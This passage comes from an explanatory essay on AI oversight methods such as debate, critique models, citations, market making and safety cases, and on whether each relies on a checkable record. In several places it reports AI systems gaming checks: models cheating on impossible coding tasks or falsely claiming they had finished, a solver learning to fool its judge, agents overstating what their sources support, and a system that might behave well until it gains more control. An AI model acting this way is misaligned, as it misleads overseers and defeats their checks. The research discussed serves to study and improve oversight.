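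The methods also assigned roughly as much confidence to political opinions as to answers to mathematics problems, though no answer key could show whether the opinions were right. Most of the methods were poor at detecting malicious computer commands after training on examples that were almost all safe, which is the kind of data a company would usually have.

The researchers discovered these failures because they had the right labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method could fail without anyone knowing if someone used it to find AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The reporter in the vault has the same problem, because a complete and consistent account of what the owner would believe passes every consistency check.

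### Forecasts and disputed markets

No record can settle a forecast until the event happens or fails to happen, but we can wait and reward forecasters then. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen. Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, whether or not anyone agrees with them.

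This works less well for advice. If a model predicts that plan A will succeed and plan B will fail, the company will choose A and never learn how B would have turned out. It could choose by lottery in a small share of cases to test the model's forecasts about plans it would otherwise reject, but few companies would do that with a plan that might ruin them.

Prediction markets let people bet on forecasts, so someone has to declare the outcome. In 2025 the betting site Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. The photographs were public, and several news organisations called the outfit a suit, but traders disagreed about whether it counted.

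Polymarket leaves such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who decided that it did not count. Voters gain tokens for siding with the majority and lose some for opposing it, so each does best by predicting how the others will vote. This may lead them to the truth when it is obvious, but otherwise they may settle on whatever answer they expect to be popular. Traders who foresee a dispute will bet on the vote instead of the event.

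A market can avoid some disputes by naming a source in advance, for example by paying out if a particular news agency calls the outfit a suit. Everyone has then accepted the record that will settle the market, but the question becomes what the agency will write. If the wording was ambiguous, cancelling the market and returning the money is fairer to the traders, but then the forecasts can't be scored.

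### Whether the answer comes in time

Some questions that seem impossible to settle become checkable later. DNA testing, for example, exposed wrongful convictions years after the trials. Long forecasts may also be partly checkable. A developer that expects its monitoring to work for five years should be willing to predict the number of serious incidents in the next three months, and could repeat this every three months for a total of 20 predictions. A run of inaccurate predictions would be a reason to act early. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence that the monitoring will keep working, since a system might behave well until it was more capable or had more control.

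Late answers are much less useful for deterrence. In the earlier example, where an author could gain 10 or lose 40 by lying, a catch rate of 0.65 easily deterred lying. Suppose the truth comes out so late that there is only a one-in-five chance the author can still be penalized. The chance of a penalty then falls to 0.13, and lying gains the author 3.5 on average.

Delay is also a problem for training. Developers replace their models every few months, so the result of a five-year forecast would arrive long after they had retired the model that made it. They could use the result to train a later model, but the earlier one would already have given its advice. An AI system that can tamper with a camera may also be able to tamper with the evidence meant to settle the forecast.

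Waiting therefore makes most sense for decisions that people repeat often and can reverse. A weather service can learn from thousands of wrong forecasts because it makes new ones every day. The blood test that helped John Thompson just before his execution date would not have helped him two months later, when he would already have been executed.

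## Which AI oversight proposals assume a checkable record

A developer training a model has to reward or reject its answers on somebody's verdict, without waiting years to learn which were right. Proposals for supervising AI differ in where that verdict comes from and whether anyone could check it.

### Nine ways to supervise a model

The most direct way to check a model's work is to have a program compare the final answer with a stored one, or run the model's code against tests. For tasks without a stored answer, developers usually train on feedback. People compare answers to train a reward model, or another AI model judges the answers. The grader may also have help, such as critiques written by a second model or citations to the evidence.

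Other proposals are for tasks too hard to grade directly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarizes *iterated amplification* as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. In *recursive reward modelling*, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes, models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and successively better ones help train more capable systems. *Weak-to-strong training* gives a strong model labels from a weaker one, in the hope that it will learn the task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. In *market making*, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, one model predicts what a person will eventually believe, and another earns rewards for arguments that change the prediction. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

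| Proposal | What serves as the record | Who can reach it | Is the assumption stated? | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically checked answers | Stored answers or tests | The training software | Yes | There is no reward |
| Human or AI feedback | Whatever the grader can check, often nothing | The grader, within limits of time and skill | Yes, as a weakness | The model learns to please the grader |
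| AI-written critiques | The text or code under review, sometimes with planted errors | The grader | Mostly | The grader can't tell real flaws from invented ones |
| Answers with citations | The cited pages | Anyone who can open them | Yes, it is the purpose of citing | Readers have to trust the model |
| Amplification and recursive reward modelling | Human judgment of the easier tasks | The people who judge them | Yes, at least in later papers | Mistakes in small answers spread to large ones |
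| Weak-to-strong training | Right answers, used for scoring | The researchers | Yes, in the way the score is defined | Training still runs, but nobody knows how well it worked |
| Debate | A text, the steps of a proof or program, or human judgment of one step | The debaters, and the judge for the part they show | Usually in the paper, less often in the title | The judge compares two unsupported stories |
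| Market making | The person's final belief | That person | Yes, in the rule for settling the market | There is still a verdict, but it may be false |
| Safety cases | Proofs, test results and logs | Mainly the developer | Yes, in the debate-based version below | Readers have to trust the developer |

### What the record is for

A method may need a record in order to run, to train a critic, or only to show whether the method works.

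Training on checked answers needs a record because it can't produce a reward without the answer key. Debate about a hidden story also needs one because the judge relies on quotations from the story.

*RLAC* (2025) relies on a checkable record to train its critic. The critic chooses a criterion that a piece of writing or code might fail, and an external validator checks only that criterion. Both the critic and the model that wrote the text then learn from the result. The text can be free-form, but the validator must be able to determine whether it meets each criterion the critic chooses.

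The 2026 debate training by Kenton and colleagues needed the right answers only to measure accuracy. Without the answer key, the judge would have given the same rewards and the training would have produced the same model, but the researchers wouldn't have known that its accuracy held up. A method tested only on questions with known answers may therefore still work on questions without an answer key. However, the judge relied on being able to recheck the algebra, and not every question allows that kind of check.

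Researchers who adjust a training run while watching its accuracy are also using the answer key, even if the model has no access to it. In the truth-serum experiment described earlier, one model started giving the same answer every time, and the researchers needed the right answers to choose a better version. A fair test of training without a record would fix every setting, including when to stop, before anyone looked at the key.

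A model's accuracy can sometimes be estimated without a complete answer key. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that no single expert knows enough to answer. An expert who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has *K* options and the expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A model with accuracy *A* will choose that option with probability *r* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), so *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*. If there are four options and the model chooses the excluded one 5% of the time, its accuracy is 85%. This estimate is less precise than an ordinary test score, because with four options an error of one point in *r* becomes three points in *A*. The method also requires the experts to be right about what they rule out.

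### Checked answers and feedback

The assumption is most explicit for training on checked answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Where and What to Reward?* that such training "applies only where answers can be verified." Even when answers can be verified, the check may not cover the whole task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

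*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) tries to extend automatic checking by turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. A program can easily check which option the model chose, but a person or another model must first decide which option is better. The answer key only records that judgment, so if the judgment was wrong, the program will consistently mark the worse option as correct.

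McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) begin *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by saying that human feedback "is fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output." Critique models are an attempt to raise that limit.

### Critics that help a human grader

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short passages. One summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, as shown in the passage by the king's name, "Minecraft Steve." People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that someone had written to mislead.

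The record here was the passage, which the graders had in front of them. Saunders and colleagues say their key assumption is that judging a critique is easier than judging the original answer, and they give the example that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." They present the results as a proof of concept for tasks that people find difficult to evaluate directly, but their graders could have checked each summary by reading a few pages.

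Saunders and colleagues also used artificial tasks, such as adding two six-digit numbers, for which a program could grade both answers and critiques. A model might say that 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, and a good critique would say that the second digit should be 4. Across their experiments, they found no clear sign that larger models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to recognize flawed answers. A critic may therefore detect an error but fail to explain it in a way the grader can check.

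McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for open-ended tasks "for which we do not have a ground-truth reward function." They created a record to train their critic, CriticGPT, by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention.

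Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to look for. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, although model critiques also included more invented problems. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs differ from natural ones and that most of their code samples were short.

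Planting errors could work for some tasks that have no answer key. A medical trial has no single correct design, but an expert can remove the control group from a good design, so the critic's trainers know at least one thing that is wrong with it. They can't plant a kind of error that no expert has thought of, and in an essay on whether a tax is fair, they would struggle to plant anything other than a false figure or a contradiction.

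Later work has put stricter demands on the critic. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a critique counts only if it includes a "witness" that a verifier can check within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction. Earlier sections called this a pointer. The critic can also object that an answer leaves out steps the verifier would need, so a model can't win just by being hard to follow. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to correct its wrong answers under criticism and penalises it for giving up right ones. This training improved accuracy on science questions with fixed answers. The paper leaves open-ended tasks to future work because they need stronger judges.

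### Citations that don't support the claim

A model that cites its sources gives the reader a record to check, as a lawyer does. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader intends to do. The usual list of links often shows only that the sources exist.

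*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) finds that models invent 3–13% of the web addresses they cite. It also reports other researchers' tests of whether the cited page supports the claim. In a 2025 benchmark, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. In a 2026 benchmark that used real requests from users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower score isn't evidence that models got worse.

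The page may also exist and support part of the claim while the claim as a whole overstates the evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They took the main conclusions from AI-written research reports and had two AI agents search the cited documents, one for supporting evidence and the other for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge model then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

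In one case, a report concluded that image generators that work with tokens, the units language models use, looked more promising than those built around a system called Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited reported that its token-based model beat a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings. But a table in the same paper showed that the token-based model scored lower on an automatic test, and the report's conclusion did not account for that result.

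These are the results on one of the four sets of questions. A score of 3 or more means the smoothing was serious enough to mislead, and 4 or more means it was severe.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
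| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Singha Roy and colleagues think agents smooth partly because they don't read enough of their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, but it was one of the two most careful systems, so reading habits can't explain most of the differences between systems.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the citation doesn't lead to it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims relied on search results that the agent had retrieved but not cited. A reader who checks only the cited page would wrongly conclude that such a claim had no support.

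Citations help with oversight only if someone checks them, and most users have little reason to look up a claim they already find plausible. An agent that looks for contrary evidence could check the citations for them, at least for claims about what the sources contain.

### Breaking a hard question into easier ones

In amplification, recursive reward modelling and the debate theorems, people judge easier parts of an answer, or judge the answer with help. According to Bowkis and colleagues, such methods "assume that a single human can provide a clear and correct judgement" of each part. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, is one of the four researchers making this criticism.

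Deciding whether the next AI model is safe to deploy might involve judging how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model tells us about the real one. Experts could disagree about that part as well as about the whole decision. Splitting up the decision still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has shown that the parts are easier to judge in AI safety research.

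Even when each part is judged correctly, the overall conclusion can be wrong if the parts share errors. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If they all depended on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, it would be at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to handle such shared errors, which could be common when copies of one model write all the papers.

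### Weak labels and predicted beliefs

Weak-to-strong training needs no right answers to run. Researchers measure its success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(*strong model trained on weak labels* − *weak model*) ÷ (*strong model trained on right answers* − *weak model*)

If the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct answers, the strong model trained on weak labels has recovered half the gap. Measuring all three accuracies requires an answer key, and so does training the strong model on correct answers. On a question nobody has answered, a developer could still train the strong model on weak labels, but couldn't calculate how much of the gap it had recovered or tell whether it had copied the weak model's mistakes.

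Market making has the opposite problem, because it always produces a verdict. When the arguments end, the person says what they believe, and the predicting model is rewarded for predicting it. In the example of the diamond and the camera, the model is rewarded for predicting the owner's belief even if the diamond is gone. Unless the arguing model knows of a test that would expose the theft, the market settles on a false belief and nobody notices.

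Researchers can test any of these methods by *sandwiching*, which means checking whether a less skilled group using a model can match a more skilled group. Kenton and colleagues (2024) list amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making and weak-to-strong training as methods that researchers could test this way. Their study replaced the skilled group with fixed right answers, which is cheaper but limits the test to questions that have them.

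### A safety case built on debate

A safety case can turn a method's assumptions into claims that a developer has to defend one by one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI system that does research in a sealed data centre for about 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a scientific paper. The developer has to argue that:

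1. training has taught the system to play the debate game well
2. playing it well means giving correct answers almost all the time
3. the system will stay that way while in use
4. the few remaining mistakes can't cause a disaster.

Only the second claim needs a record. Buhl and colleagues write that "we cannot directly verify if the system's outputs are true," so they compare debate with an imaginary process called M. M would generate every possible argument and counterargument and use a simulated human judge to decide every branch. Running M would take far too much computation, but a mathematical proof could show that debate gives nearly the same answers. The developer would then need to show that M's answers are true.

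That last step depends on human judgment. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking human judges' answers against known ones in fields such as mathematics, but note that the results may not carry over to other fields. In those fields, a developer could only check whether the judgments look reasonable and avoid known biases. M could also go wrong if a debater used a word in different senses in different branches, since each judge sees only the end of one branch.

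The sketch checks the final paper more strictly by requiring it to pass several debates. Suppose a false paper gets through one debate 10% of the time. If the errors were independent, only 0.1% of false papers would get through three debates. But if a paper succeeds because it appeals to a bias that all the judges share, it may well pass every time.

Buhl and colleagues are open about this assumption. They say that nobody can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch, and they expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

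*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that developers would use safety cases for AI alignment to justify a system after building it, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The older practice would also produce a better record, because a developer who kept updating the case would have to account for each new incident. Outsiders would still need access to the incident reports to check it.

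### Whether the assumption is silent

Most of these papers state what they depend on. Kenton and colleagues (2026) say the "most critical" open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to areas without verifiable answers. Elasky and colleagues call that possibility "a hypothesis warranting further work, not a finding from our experiments," and their abstract limits the conclusions to verifiable domains.

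Titles are less specific. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions neither code nor puzzles, and debate helped in only three of the five pairings, so a reader who saw only the title would expect a more general result. Khan and colleagues' abstract has a similar problem, as noted earlier.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. It uses one model to check another's answers without an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a checking model of the same size from a different family worked as well as a much stronger one. The paper concludes that such a model is "a sufficient and efficient verifier" for knowledge questions with a restricted answer format. But the test measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones on questions whose answers are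 known. It doesn't show that the verifier is sufficient on new questions, where both models may give the same wrong answer.

Practical advice can also assume a checkable record. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for their two conditions before using debate. To find out whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, a developer needs answers that have already been accurately marked as right or wrong. A developer without such answers in the relevant field would have to test the critic on code and hope that the result applied to that field.

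It is therefore unfair to accuse most of the papers of silence about this assumption, but the criticism partly applies to their titles and to anyone who cites them without mentioning their limits. The papers also rarely distinguish between needing a record to run a method and needing one to measure how well it works, so readers may overestimate or underestimate how much the method depends on a record.

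### Does skill at criticism carry over?

The strongest defence of these experiments is that researchers can measure how well a method works only where they know the answers. Without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues would have seen the lone solver's rewards rising and concluded that it was improving, when it was learning to fool the judge. A method that fails on mathematics probably won't do better on questions that are harder to grade, so these tests can at least rule out bad methods.

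Defenders can add that some skills in criticism are general. A critic that learns to notice skipped steps in a proof might also notice them in a policy argument, though the evidence for this is mixed.

*Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a small model to criticise code, then tested it on logic puzzles. The trained model scored 6.1 points higher on average than the original, while a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning improved much less. This shows that the skill can carry over to a different task, although the puzzles, like the coding problems, had right answers.

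McAleese and colleagues tried their code critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless." Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic found a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

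The comparison overstates the critic's effect because the 24%, unlike the 6%, comes only from answers the critic had flagged. The critique may also have persuaded some reviewers that a harmless detail was serious. Still, the critic evidently found some real problems outside programming. A better test would show reviewers a mix of real and invented critiques and measure how often they accepted each.

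Yin and colleagues compared training on checked answers with training on a reward model's scores. They started with a small model that had not yet learned to hold conversations. They tested open-ended conversation with AlpacaEval, in which another AI model chooses the better of two responses.

| Training | Correct on a mathematics test | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
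| 5,000 mathematics problems, checked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| 5,000 conversation prompts, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checked mathematics improved conversation, but by less than half as much as training on conversation. Adding more checkable questions didn't seem to help, since a model trained on 46 times as many, from a wider range of subjects, reached only 30.3%. But AlpacaEval measures what an AI judge prefers, which is close to what the reward model was trained to predict. The result shows that training on checked answers does little to teach a pleasing style, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such training teaches sound judgment on questions without a record.

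The clearest evidence against carry-over comes from programming itself. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics could predict which pieces of an AI agent's work would succeed. Success meant passing tests in benchmarks, while in real projects it could mean that maintainers accepted the change or that the agent's code survived into the final version.

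Critics trained only on benchmarks scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on real outcomes. The score is the probability that a critic ranks a random success above a random failure, so they did no better than guessing. Noise may explain some of this, because a project can discard good code for reasons unrelated to its quality. But the same research group's critics did better when their training included real outcomes, so noise can't explain all of it.

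Critics carried over better from real use to benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained a critic on more than 150,000 pieces of work from real use, only about 4% of which had labels for code survival. For the rest, it learned to predict 24 features of the interaction, such as whether the agent had tested its work too little or the user had become frustrated. The critic then chose among eight attempts at each benchmark task. On tasks where the choice could affect the result, its picks succeeded 15.9 percentage points more often than random ones. Developers who want critics for messy tasks may therefore need at least some feedback from those tasks.

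For the hardest tasks, even successful generalisation would be hard to recognise because, as Bowkis and colleagues put it, "you cannot directly measure generalisation if you cannot evaluate performance on the true task." As a substitute, they suggest using tasks that an expert can grade but a non-expert can't, to see whether a method helps the non-expert. They also suggest using research questions that scientists answered after a model's training data ended, so that the model has to argue without having seen the result.

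The second substitute is closer to real oversight because nobody in the debate could look up the answer, yet the experimenters could still score the verdict. For the test to be valid, they would have to stop the models from searching the web and set the rules of the debate before looking at any scores. Scientists would already have answered the questions, though, and answered questions may be easier to argue about than open ones.
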